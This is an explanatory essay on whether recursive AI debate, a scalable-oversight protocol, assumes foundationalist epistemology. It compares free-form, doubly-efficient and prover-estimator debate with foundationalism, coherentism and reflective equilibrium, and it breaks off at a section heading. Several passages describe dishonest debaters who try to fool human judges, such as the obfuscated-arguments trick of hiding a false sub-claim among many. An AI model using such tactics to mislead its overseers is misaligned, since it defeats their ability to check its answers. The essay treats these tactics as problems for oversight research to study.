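# Does recursive AI debate assume a foundationalist theory of justification?

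## What are recursive debate, foundationalism and coherentism?

Recursive debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check themselves. Two AI systems argue over an answer. They split the claim into sub-claims, choose one, and split that one again, until they reach something a human judge can decide directly. Foundationalism and coherentism are theories from epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. Foundationalists hold that justification ultimately rests on beliefs that need no support from others. Coherentists deny that such beliefs exist, and hold that a belief is justified by its relations of support with the rest of a system. Little published work connects recursive debate with these theories, and no single publication seems to state the whole argument that links them.

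### The debate game

AI developers train their systems partly by having people judge what the systems do. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe the limits of this method. For some tasks, such as labelling a picture, a person can show the system what to do. For others, a person can only judge the result. Someone may be unable to work a robot's controls through a backflip, for example, but can still see whether the robot managed one. For the hardest tasks, a person can neither produce a good answer nor recognise one, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues expect such tasks to matter more if AI systems come to match or exceed human abilities across many tasks, since human feedback could then no longer steer the systems reliably. Researchers call this problem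 scalable oversight.

One remedy is to have a second AI system look for the flaws. But its criticism may be flawed too, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the second a chance to answer that reply. Irving and his co-authors made this exchange a game. Both systems see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and names the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The debates take place during training, and a system that has learned to win them can afterwards answer questions without debating.

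The hope depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues called an empirical matter. In their first test, a toy experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. That is a large gain, but the judge was not a person, and every pixel it saw was genuine, whereas statements in English can be false.

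A debate continues until one side believes that no further statement of its own would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Their example shows why it doesn't end as soon as the judge feels ready to decide. Alice and Bob are advising someone on a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt ready to decide after any of these moves, but would have reached different decisions at different points.

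### From a large claim to a small one

In a recursive debate, the players take turns, and each round makes the dispute smaller. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a pull request, which is a set of changes that a programmer asks to merge into a shared body of code. One AI system writes a long, complicated pull request, and another reviews it and tries to find something wrong. The human overseer doesn't have time to read all of it and might not understand it.

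The reviewer begins by claiming that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The reviewer picks out one step, a call to a library (code that somebody else wrote and the program reuses), and denies that the library does what the coder needs. The coder points to the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the production environment, where the finished program will run, has a different version of the library from the one in the documentation. Seen from the coder's side, the claim in dispute has shrunk like this:

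1. The pull request is correct.
2. This function returns the right value on this input.
3. At this step, the library function behaves as the coder describes.
4. The documentation that describes this behaviour matches the version in production.

A person can check the last claim in a minute, without understanding the other three very well.

The full argument for the pull request forms a tree. The top claim branches into claims about every function, which branch into claims about inputs and steps, and so on until they reach leaves, which are sub-claims the judge decides without further argument. The debate follows only one path from the top claim to a leaf. According to Irving and colleagues, the entire tree is the reason an answer is right, and the path is only evidence about the tree, just as one game of Go between two strong players is evidence about which opening move was better.

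Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human debaters, explained in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan why a single path can be evidence about the whole argument tree. One debater has the tree in mind, and the other moves down through it looking for a flawed leaf. If a capable opponent has searched for the worst leaf and the one it found is sound, the rest of the tree is probably sound too. This inference is only as reliable as the opponent's search. Barnes added that a judge can learn little from a transcript in which one side wins unless the losing side was playing well.

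Counting prime numbers is a cleaner example, because the question splits exactly. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below 2<sup>n</sup>. Alice states a total for the whole range and for each half, and the judge checks that the two halves add up. If the overall total is false, the total for at least one half is also false, and Bob says which. They then split that half the same way, and after n halvings they are disputing a single number, which the judge tests for primality. For numbers up to about a million, this takes twenty rounds. The judge does one addition per round and one primality test at the end, which is enough to expose a false total if Bob always picks a half whose total is false.

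Irving and colleagues generalised the point. Let H(q, x, y) be the judge's verdict on question q after Alice has said x and Bob has replied y, where 1 means that Alice wins. Alice has a winning first move exactly when some x wins against every possible y, or in symbols ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect players can lead a judge of modest computing power to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since real debaters are not perfect players and real judges are not algorithms.

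The search for the bad leaf can also fail even when nobody is careless. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a dishonest debater who claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, so they know that one of her sub-claims is false. But they would have to factor the number to find out which one, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their protocol, prover-estimator debate, to reduce it. The opponent in that protocol assigns probabilities to the sub-claims and no longer has to pick the false one.

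### The regress of reasons

Philosophers asked where an argument may stop long before computer scientists did. Suppose I believe that the rubbish will be collected tomorrow, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. My belief rests on two others, that tomorrow is Tuesday and that collections happen every Tuesday. These need reasons too, perhaps a glance at the calendar and a memory of earlier weeks, and somebody could then ask why I trust the calendar. I need an answer, because a belief I hold for no good reason cannot support another. If I predict that Fred will die soon because he has cancer, but only have a hunch that he has cancer, my prediction is no better supported than the hunch.

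The regress problem is that every reason seems to need another reason behind it. Aristotle knew of the problem, and the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus used it to argue for suspending judgement. Berker (2015), in *Coherentism via Graphs*, lists the four traditional answers: the chain of reasons stops somewhere, it never ends, it loops back on itself, or none of these works and no belief has any justification.

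Foundationalists say that the chain of justification stops at basic beliefs, which are justified without depending on any other beliefs. My belief that I have a headache is a standard example, since I don't seem to infer it from any other belief. Foundationalists also say that every other justified belief ultimately depends on basic beliefs. The philosopher William Alston, quoted in Klein's *Infinitism*, put this second claim in terms of a tree, saying that a belief that gets its justification from others is justified only if "every branch" of its justificatory tree ends in an immediately justified belief.

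The usual argument for foundationalism works by eliminating the alternatives. Bonjour (1978), in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, thought that this argument explained the view's durability better than the view's own plausibility did. He also pointed out that the argument is incomplete until someone has examined the remaining option as closely as the rejected ones. Examples such as the belief that one has a headache directly support the claim that some beliefs are basic, but not the further claim that all other justified beliefs must depend on them.

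Stopping the regress of justification does not require certainty, although foundationalism has a reputation for demanding it, largely because of Descartes. A belief needs some justification of its own to stop the regress, but it can have that and still be false. If a disc looks red to me, my experience may justify me in believing that it is red, even though it could be a white disc under a red lamp. I would give up the belief if someone showed me the lamp. According to moderate foundationalism, basic beliefs are fallible and open to revision in this way, and they may gain further support from their fit with other beliefs. Versions of the view differ on how much they need that support. On one version that BonJour describes, basic beliefs are sufficiently justified without it. On another, which he calls weak foundationalism, each basic belief starts with only a little credibility, too little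 for knowledge, and needs coherence with other such beliefs to increase it.

Infinitists accept that the chain of reasons never ends, and deny that this is a problem. Asked about the rubbish, an infinitist would give the calendar as a reason, then a reason for trusting the calendar, and would expect to find another whenever somebody asked. Each answer adds support to the original belief. Critics object that nobody can run through infinitely many reasons, and infinitists reply that nobody has to, so long as a further reason is available when it is needed. Klein argues against stopping the chain by imagining a "Wednesday Foundationalist", who counts as basic any belief that a person forms on a Wednesday. Nobody holds this view, because nobody supposes that Wednesday beliefs are more likely to be true than others. So a proper stopping place must have some feature that does make it more likely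 to be true, and whoever names that feature has given a further reason, which continues the chain. Many foundationalists answer that a basic belief must have such a feature, but that the believer need not be able to cite it.

The sceptic rejects every solution and concludes that I am not justified in believing that there will be a collection tomorrow, or in believing anything else. Few philosophers accept this, and it is awkward to argue for, since it implies that no one could be justified in believing it.

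### Two kinds of coherentism

The remaining option is the loop, in which beliefs support one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives an example from a criminal case: John was at the scene of the robbery, he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and he deposited a large sum of money in his bank account the next day. None of these claims follows logically from the other two, but each is more probable if the other two are true. A coherentist thinks that beliefs owe their justification to relations of mutual support like these, with no basic beliefs underneath.

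Coherentism can be understood in two ways. A linear coherentist thinks justification passes along a chain and allows the chain to close into a circle, so that A justifies B, B justifies C, and C justifies A. But if A has to be justified before it can justify anything else, and it gets its justification by way of C, then A must be justified before it is justified. Berker says coherentism looks "stupid" when drawn like this, but he blames the drawing. Most beliefs rest on several others at once, and philosophers who reduce that branching structure to a single line, to make the regress easier to state, leave out what coherentists care about.

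Holistic coherentists reject the idea that justification passes along a chain from one belief to the next. They think a whole system of beliefs is justified if the beliefs fit together well enough, and a single belief is justified by its place in that system, so no belief has to come first. The beliefs about John's gun, his deposit and his presence at the scene are justified as a group or not at all. According to *Lecture 17* (2025), a handout from a university epistemology course, almost all actual coherentists have been holistic, and Klein doubts that anyone ever held the linear version. An argument that defeats only circular chains of justification therefore doesn't refute the coherentism that most coherentists hold.

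Coherentism is not as clearly separate from foundationalism as these labels suggest. Klein, following Ernest Sosa, argues that holistic coherentism is a one-step foundationalism, in which every belief is basic because it belongs to a coherent set. The argument has some force, since coherentists also have to explain why belonging to such a set counts in a belief's favour. But foundationalists normally define a basic belief as one whose justification does not depend on other beliefs. On that definition, a belief justified entirely by its coherence with others is not basic, and the two views remain distinct. Coherentism has also lost support. Berker, who defends a version of it, wrote in 2015 that almost everyone was now a foundationalist.

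Recursive debate may implicitly assume foundationalism, because it treats a claim as established only through a tree whose branches end in leaves that a judge can decide one at a time. If so, it may be poorly suited to questions on which the considerations support each other. This is often the case in philosophy, where people use the method of reflective equilibrium, adjusting general principles and judgements about cases to each other until they fit.

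## Does recursive debate assume that justification rests on foundations?

A leaf in a recursive debate is less like a foundationalist's basic belief than it seems. Debate researchers make an assumption about how people can check an answer, while foundationalists make a claim about what justifies a belief, and someone could accept either without the other. Debate protocols also differ in how much of the assumption about checking they need.

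### The assumption

The plainest statement of the assumption is in the comments on Abram Demski's online essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Demski, an AI alignment researcher, tried to defend debate without relying on "factored cognition", the idea that people can solve hard problems by dividing them into small pieces and solving each piece separately. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied by distinguishing two versions of that idea.

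In the strong version, a person facing any question can either answer it correctly or divide it into sub-questions and combine their answers to reach the right one. In the weak version, which is the weak factored cognition hypothesis, the person doesn't have to find the division. For any question with a correct answer, there merely exists a tree of sub-questions and answers that meets these conditions:

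- A person can verify the answer at every leaf.
- A person can verify every other answer in the tree, on the assumption that the answers directly below it are correct.
- A person never approves a wrong answer when the answers below it are right.

Debate needs only the weak version because the debaters find the tree, but they must be capable enough to find it. Iterated amplification, a related training method in which a person divides questions into parts and AI systems answer the parts, needs the strong version.

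Shah argues that if such a tree exists, an honest debater who can find it should win. She states her answer and the answers to its sub-questions. Her opponent must dispute one of these or concede, and each dispute moves the debate one level closer to a leaf, where the judge can see that she is right. This argument assumes that the opponent must attack her tree. Demski pointed out that under many rules the opponent could instead build his own tree, which might never end.

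In Demski's example, a debater claims that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. The step is valid, since 2 + 2 would be 5 if 2 + 3 were 6. He can defend 2 + 3 = 6 by appealing to 2 + 4 = 7, and so on forever. The judge finds no fault with any step and never reaches a leaf that would expose the error. Shah agreed that the hypothesis should probably require a finite tree. Another commenter suggested making each debater commit to a whole tree in advance, so that the opponent can object to any part that never ends.

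Brown-Cohen and colleagues build a similar structure into the mathematics of prover-estimator debate. Definition 5.1 in the July 2026 version of their paper describes a "recursive decomposition" of a problem. It starts from a complete proof that an answer is right, which may be far too long for anyone to read. Each leaf is a question about a small part of this proof, and the correct answer to it is whatever a human judge would say about that part. They model the judge as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no. The correct answer to any question higher up then follows from the answers one level below it. Slightly simplified, the rule is

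z<sub>k</sub> = M(x, y, z<sub>k−1</sub>)

where x is the original problem, y is the list of sub-questions, z<sub>k−1</sub> is the list of their correct answers, and M is a fixed procedure for combining them. In the simplest case, M just checks that everything below is true. A proof of 1,024 steps is right if both halves of it are right, each half is right if both of its own halves are, and after ten divisions every question concerns a single step.

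Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the rule as "answers at k-1 support answers at k." Their definition does not provide for support in the other direction. Shah's hypothesis covers every question with a correct answer, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their results only for problems whose answers have proofs that somebody could check step by step with the help of human judgement. Their theorems do not imply that philosophical questions have such proofs.

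### Three commitments

No published work seems to divide this assumption into parts, but it contains three commitments, and a protocol can have one without the others:

- **Termination:** every line of splitting ends after a finite number of steps.
- **One-way support:** a claim gets its support from the claims below it, and never supports them in return. Claims that sit side by side do not support each other either.
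- **Isolation:** the judge decides each leaf without relying on the rest of the debate.

Infinitists would reject termination, since they think that chains of reasons never end. Coherentists can accept it, because a system of beliefs can be finite. They object to one-way support, because it rules out beliefs that justify each other, and to isolation, because it assumes that a judge can assess a leaf apart from the system it belongs to. Strict foundationalists accept all three commitments. Moderate foundationalists accept termination but want looser versions of the other two, so that coherence can also provide support.

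### How the protocols compare

| Protocol | Termination | One-way support | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form debate (2018) | Yes, through a limit on statements | Not required | No: the judge reads the whole exchange |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Yes: the argument has a fixed length | Yes, from earlier steps to later ones | In part: the judge also sees the earlier steps that the disputed step uses |
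| Prover-estimator debate (2026) | Yes, after a fixed number of rounds | Yes, although one debater considers neighbouring claims together | Yes |

The free-form game leaves the judge the most freedom, including the freedom to doubt Alice's last statement because it fits badly with her earlier ones. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate between people over whether a photograph, which the judge cannot see, shows a cat or a dog. Alice honestly says that it is a cat and that the centre of a certain small rectangle is its green eye. Bob has to explain the green, so he says that the animal is a dog on a lawn and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show at the top or bottom of the rectangle. This is a coherentist sort of objection, because it faults Bob's story for not fitting its surroundings. The debate still ends with something like a foundation, because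 the two narrow their dispute to one pixel, which Alice reveals.

Irving and colleagues also considered a judge who can follow only three statements at a time in a debate of a hundred. In theory this judge loses little power, much as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking each move against the rules and counting the final score. But they thought people judging this way might make more mistakes, so they had doubts about adding isolation as a restriction on free-form debate.

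Termination matters more to them. They count the method as having failed if every new statement is still changing the judge's mind when a debate ends, and they suggest checking for this by asking judges for their opinion during the debate. Some disputes are too long to settle in the time available. An honest debater should say so, but she has to prove it. If the question is who would win a certain board game, and the debate allows a hundred moves, Alice can claim that a hundred are too few and prove it by lasting that long against Bob's best attempts to finish the game.

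The rules of the free-form game do not require one-way support, but Irving and colleagues expect good players to follow a single line of argument. In the holiday debate, Alice would lose if she switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, because Bob's suggestion of Bali had already beaten Alaska. When a conclusion depends on many considerations at once, they propose that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other attack any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly if the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not work otherwise.

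*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a method that can work without recursion. Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob marks one step as a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. One of the paper's examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher's plan excludes any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves one study out and estimates a three-quarters probability that a person would find such a flaw in it. If Bob disputes her estimate, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find such a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

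The judge in this protocol sees the disputed step along with the earlier steps it uses, and takes those earlier steps as given. If the plan told raters to compare each study with those already reviewed, the question could include that comparison. Support would still run only from earlier steps to later ones. If the fortieth study showed that a measurement technique in the first thirty-nine was faulty, the judge could not go back and change the earlier verdicts. The plan would have to include a further step for reconsidering them, and somebody would have to think of that in advance.

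Prover-estimator debate goes back to recursion, with Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator. Alice begins by stating her answer, and Bob gives his probability for the claim in question. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice states whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a joint distribution over the sub-claims, which means a probability for every combination of true and false.
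4. A random draw from this distribution fixes which sub-claims count as true, and the procedure M turns them into a verdict on the current claim. Alice gains points if the verdict departs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it departs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the next round begins with Bob's probability for that sub-claim alone.

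In the last round, the human judge's verdict replaces the random draw. The judge sees only the relevant part of the proof. Alice has to supply this part "with no other debate context", so she cannot tailor it to the dispute.

Connections between neighbouring claims can count only in the joint distribution. Suppose a program works only if both of its modules work, and both modules rely on the same library. Bob thinks that the modules will either both work or both fail, with a probability of 1/2 for each outcome. This gives the program a 1/2 chance of working, compared with 1/4 if he had treated the modules as independent. The protocol can detect that difference. If Bob had first given the program 1/2 and then treated the modules as independent, Alice could expect to gain 1/4 of a point for calling his first figure too high, before applying a scaling factor that makes later rounds worth more.

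But the probability that the first module works is 1/2 either way, and this is the only number that Bob's distribution contributes to the next round. The connection between the modules affects the claim above them but has no effect on later rounds. If Alice chooses the first module, the rest of the debate does not involve the second.

### Checking and justifying

All this describes how a judge checks a claim, which need not match how the claim is justified. Suppose two numbers add up to 10 and differ by 2. The numbers depend on each other in a circle, and neither comes first, but anyone can check the answer "6 and 4" by testing each condition separately. That check is a small tree with two leaves, one for each condition.

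The debaters' own reasoning doesn't have to follow the structure of the tree either. In the prime-counting game, Alice may have found her total without halving the range, since some algorithms are much faster than testing every number. Irving and colleagues stress that debate does not restrict how the AI systems work internally. They compare this with the systems that taught themselves Go, whose neural networks are not structured like a game tree. An AI system could hold its views for entirely coherentist reasons and still defend them by splitting them into smaller claims.

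However, Irving and colleagues described the whole tree of arguments as the reason an answer is right, which makes the tree sound like more than a checking device. This description suits Go, where a move is good because of how the possible continuations turn out. It suits ethics less well, because if a principle and a judgement about a case support each other, it is hard to say which belongs lower in the tree.

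The tree fits mathematics best, and much of the theory of debate comes from mathematics. In *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues describe a "geometrical" conception of good argument, in which a reasoner should build only on solid premises and make sure that every step follows from them. They expect to find this conception among mathematicians, computer scientists and logicians. It comes close to making foundationalism part of what a proof is. They also describe several rival conceptions. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, for example, thought that the standards for a good argument depend on the field. Scientists can support a finding by showing that the study followed good practice for replication, which is not how pure mathematicians establish theorems. Anyone who applies the geometrical standard to other fields needs to explain why it applies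 there.

The distinction between checking and justifying defeats the crudest form of the charge that recursive debate assumes foundationalism. The weak factored cognition hypothesis requires only that every correct answer has a tree-shaped check, which a coherentist can accept. The requirement is still demanding, because it covers questions on which the considerations support each other. The two numbers were easy to check because the conditions were fixed beforehand and each gave a definite yes or no. Someone would have to show that an ethical dispute can be put into a similar form.

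How demanding the hypothesis is also depends on what "correct" means. Demski offered a counterexample in which Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, and no evidence of this survives. "Fish" is then the correct answer to a question about that lunch, but no tree of arguments could establish it. Shah replied that by a correct answer he meant roughly what people would justifiably believe after a long time to reflect, which in this case is that nobody can tell. He later said that he generally hoped to get such answers from debate, but that in the discussion he had been relying on a narrower idea of a correct answer, as one whose supporting arguments eventually meet no successful objection.

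The reply about reflection brings the hypothesis much closer to epistemology, because it means that anything people could justifiably believe after long reflection must have a finite tree whose leaves they can verify one at a time. This requirement is still weaker than foundationalism, because it concerns how people could support a belief and leaves open what their justification rests on. But someone who thinks reflection works by adjusting beliefs to each other has good reason to doubt the hypothesis.

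### Fallible leaves

Defenders of recursive debate can also point out that judges make mistakes. If judgments at the leaves are fallible, recursive debate assumes at most moderate foundationalism, which is far less contentious than a foundationalism that requires certainty.

The protocols allow for error to different degrees. In the model behind prover-estimator debate, the correct answer to a leaf is by definition whatever the judge says, so the judge cannot be wrong about a leaf. This is a simplification, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention systematic human error as a problem for future protocols to address. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate has a more realistic judge, who gives each possible answer with a certain probability and so may answer differently if asked again.

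Small errors in these probabilities can add up. In an argument of a thousand steps, an error of one in a thousand at each step could change the result completely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that if the judge's probabilities shift by at most ε, the probability of the final verdict shifts by less than K times ε, where K is fixed for that argument. The number of human judgements the protocol needs grows with the square of K. Under this limit, an honest debater can win at least 60% of the time when the claim is true, and an honest opponent can keep a false claim from winning more than 40% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap. They leave open what happens when a judge is consistently wrong about some questions, as someone with a strong prejudice would be.

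So recursive debate can tolerate fallible leaves. But moderate foundationalists also want to be able to revise a basic belief when it conflicts with everything else they have good reason to believe. Judging each leaf in isolation rules this out. If the judge's verdict on a leaf conflicted with ten well-supported claims elsewhere in the tree, a moderate foundationalist would look at the leaf again. In prover-estimator debate the verdict is final, and Bob can lose points for having expected a different one, however good his reasons were. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges to counter bias. This would make individual verdicts more reliable if the judges do not all share the bias, but it would not let one leaf correct another.

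Isolation also means that each leaf needs enough support of its own for the judge to accept it. This excludes the weak foundationalism that BonJour described, which relies on coherence to supply the rest of the support. Recursive debate works well when the judge has to compare two version numbers, because she needs no further support. But a judge deciding whether it would be wrong to break a particular promise may have only a tentative opinion, which she would hold more firmly if she saw that it agreed with her opinions about similar cases. Recursive debate suits that question poorly because she has to judge it in isolation.

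No leaf can be completely isolated, though. The judge who compares version numbers trusts her screen, knows what the numbers mean and remembers where the production system displays them. A coherentist would say that her verdict is justified by its fit with all of this. She cannot rely on the rest of the debate, but she still relies on her other beliefs, so a leaf is basic only relative to the debate. A coherentist can therefore use recursive debate, but the coherence that justifies the leaf then depends on what the judge already believes. The debaters cannot examine those beliefs, and people wanted debate for questions that a judge's existing beliefs are not enough to settle.

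### Stopping where nobody objects

People who argue with each other stop giving reasons when they reach something nobody wants to dispute, and they seldom trace their reasons back to basic beliefs. The philosopher Michael Williams has defended a "default and challenge" account of justification, on which people are entitled to many of their beliefs without defending them until somebody gives a reason for doubt. Michael Rescorla uses the name dialectical foundationalism for the view that some claims in a discussion need no defence against a bare demand for reasons. He rejects this view about the rules of discussion but accepts foundationalism about the justification of beliefs, so the two are separate questions.

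A leaf might be only a stopping point of this kind. Bricman and colleagues describe a school of argumentation theory, founded by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, which holds that an argument is valid if no opponent has a strategy for undermining it in a regulated dialogue. Alice wins a debate between perfect players under almost exactly this condition. In practice, too, debates often end without anyone checking a leaf. In free-form debate, one side resigns. When people use an AI system trained by doubly-efficient debate, no human judges anything, and people trust Alice's answer as long as Bob raises no objection.

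The photograph game explains why Bob's silence can be good evidence. Each debater may reveal only one pixel per game, but Alice can describe the colour of as many pixels as she likes, because Bob could win at once by revealing any pixel she had lied about. If he doesn't, he has in effect admitted that she is telling the truth. This works only because the pixels are there to reveal and nobody can fake them. Irving and colleagues note that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if no one ever uncovers the coin. Even in a debate that never reaches a leaf, the judge can accept unchallenged claims by default because a challenge would have led to a leaf she could check.

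In his essay, Demski tries to do without foundations. He starts from Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that whenever an outcome would violate a person's values, there is some way to explain to that person why. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater, and he adds the assumption that bad defeaters have defeaters of their own. In his version of debate, the judge assesses each new argument on its merits, assuming for the moment that nobody will defeat it. A debater who seems to have defeated the previous argument gains one point, and the opponent loses two. The penalty is larger than the reward so that a beaten debater will prefer conceding to bluffing.

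In Demski's example, someone who has found a $100 bill asks two AI systems what to do with it. The first recommends buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and recommends taking doughnuts to work. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat the doughnuts. The debate ends when the second concedes because it has nothing more to say, without the judge having verified a leaf. Demski accepted that this version would be less powerful. He claimed only that it could help with problems where a person can recognise a good answer once somebody explains it, and made no claim about the enormous trees that Irving and his co-authors had in mind.

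Shah replied that if every bad argument has a defeater that the debaters can find, then the best objections and the best replies to them again form a tree. Some of its leaves are answers to questions of the form "What is the best objection to this?" The judge would take these on trust, since a perfect opponent would already have made any better objection. Demski answered that the judge cannot verify such leaves, because perfect play is extremely hard to check. Shah then stated a special version of the hypothesis in which these leaves count as verified automatically. Demski granted that a person with a perfectly trained debate system would have something like an automatic check, but he still denied that every correct answer would have a tree, citing Plato's lunch as one reason.

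In a summary added for later readers, Demski reports that Shah conceded that Demski's assumptions do not seem to imply the weak factored cognition hypothesis. Demski conceded that his scoring rule helps only under strange assumptions, under which debate looks likely to fail anyway. Shah's concession means that a case for debate does not have to rely on factored cognition, as Demski held.

Shah argued that debate does require at least some good arguments to have no defeater that would convince the judge. If every argument, good or bad, had one, nothing in the game would separate honest debaters from dishonest ones, and the winner might be whoever speaks last. Demski was reluctant to assume even this. He suspected that for almost any claim there is some string of words that would talk a person out of it, and preferred to hope that AI systems would find honest objections more easily than dishonest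 ones during training. Shah agreed that someone could defend debate on those grounds. Demski remarked that spelling out the argument had somewhat lowered his confidence in debate.

An argument that nobody can defeat is a stopping point, but it is not a basic belief, because it may draw on other claims that may support each other. Demski's version of debate thus keeps a form of termination, since objections have to run out, but gives up one-way support and isolation. A coherentist could take part without reservations, because "that doesn't fit with the other things you believe" would be a good objection. However, the judge has to weigh whole arguments, and recursive debate was meant to avoid this by reducing each dispute to something small enough to check.

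## How does reflective equilibrium justify a philosophical claim?

Philosophers who use reflective equilibrium begin with judgements they already hold and look for principles that would explain them. Where the two conflict, they revise one or the other until all their judgements and principles fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and people use it far more often than they endorse it by name. Anyone who tests a principle against an example, and then changes either the principle or their view of the example, is probably using it. At the end, the principles and judgements are reasons for each other.

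### Rules of logic and principles of justice

Nelson Goodman described reflective equilibrium before it had a name. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, a lecture from his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, he asked what justifies a prediction, and began with the easier question of what justifies a deduction. The usual answer is that a good deduction follows valid rules, but then something must make the rules valid. Goodman thought they are valid because they match the deductions that people actually make and accept. Some philosophers had appealed instead to self-evident axioms, and others to the nature of the human mind.

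Nelson Goodman admitted that it looks circular to justify deductions by the rules and the rules by the deductions. He called the circle virtuous because, when a rule and an inference conflict, either can be revised. Traditional logicians, for instance, allowed the step from "all As are Bs" to "some As are Bs". But a landowner can truthfully say that all trespassers pay a fine even if nobody ever trespasses, and it doesn't follow that some trespassers pay one, so modern logicians amended the rule. In other cases, logicians keep the rule and reject the inference. They reject the inference from "rain always makes the street wet" and "the street is wet" to "it has rained", for example, because it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change.

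Goodman wrote that when people adjust rules of inference and particular inferences to fit each other, "in the agreement achieved lies the only justification needed for either." He thought the same about predictions, and he compared the process with defining a word. A definition of "fish" has to cover most of the animals that people already call fish, but people may accept one that excludes whales even if they used to call whales fish.

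John Rawls applied this approach to ethics and gave it its name. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first edition 1971), he looked for principles of justice by asking what people would choose if they did not know their own wealth, talents or position in society. The answer depends on how one describes this imaginary choice, so Rawls had to justify his description. He did so by working "from both ends". He started with modest conditions that most people accept, such as that nobody should be able to tailor the principles to their own circumstances. He then compared the resulting principles with the judgements about justice that people feel surest of, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. If the principles contradict one of these judgements, either the description of the choice or the judgement has to change. Rawls called the firmest judgements "provisional fixed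 points" because he expected any theory of justice to fit them but thought that even they could be revised.

Rawls starts from considered judgements, which are those a person makes in good conditions for judging. He excludes judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Some critics think this excludes too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right views who feels some pull towards equality and liberty but has little confidence in it. If he discards every hesitant judgement at the start, he loses the ones that favour equality and liberty before he has found any principle that might support them.

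Rawls described the justification of his principles as "a matter of the mutual support of many considerations". He did not claim that they were self-evident or followed from anything self-evident. He also warned that an equilibrium may not last, because a new case or argument can upset it.

### Four claims about killing and saving

A small example makes the method easier to follow. It has two principles and two judgements about cases:

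- **U:** We should always do whatever maximises welfare.
- **M:** Harming someone as a means is worse than harming someone as a side effect.
- **T:** It is wrong to kill one patient in order to save five others with his organs.
- **S:** It is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from a track where it would kill five people to a track where it would kill one.

Suppose Anna's considered judgements are T and S, and she is confident of both. She first tries to explain them with U. U explains S well, because five deaths are a greater loss than one. But the numbers are the same in the hospital, so U implies that the surgeon should kill the patient, at least if nobody finds out and no other bad consequences follow. Since this conflicts with T, she could give up T, which philosophers call biting the bullet, or look for a different principle.

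M fits both of Anna's judgements. The surgeon needs the patient's death, or at least his organs, to save the five. The person who diverts the trolley would save the five even if the other track were empty. M is only a comparison, so it can't settle either case by itself. Anna also has to believe that saving five lives justifies causing a death as a side effect but not as a means. With that addition, M explains why she judges the two cases differently.

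U and M also conflict with each other. If only total welfare matters, a death counts the same whether it is a means or a side effect. The relations between the four claims are therefore as follows:

| Pair | Relation |
|---|---|
| U and S | Support |
| M and S | Support |
| M and T | Support |
| U and T | Conflict |
| U and M | Conflict |
| T and S | No direct relation |

These relations form a loop. U supports S, S supports M, M supports T, and T conflicts with U. Anna cannot find a foundational claim from which to justify the others. M gives her a reason to trust T by identifying something about the surgeon's act that could make it wrong. T gives her a reason to prefer M to U, which S cannot do because it fits both principles equally well. She needs both S and T to reach M, because T alone would also fit a simple ban on killing.

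She cannot consistently accept all four claims. She can resolve the conflict by giving up U and keeping M, T and S, or by giving up M and T and keeping U and S. The first option preserves both of the judgements she began with, so for now she has reason to prefer it.

### How a background theory can change the result

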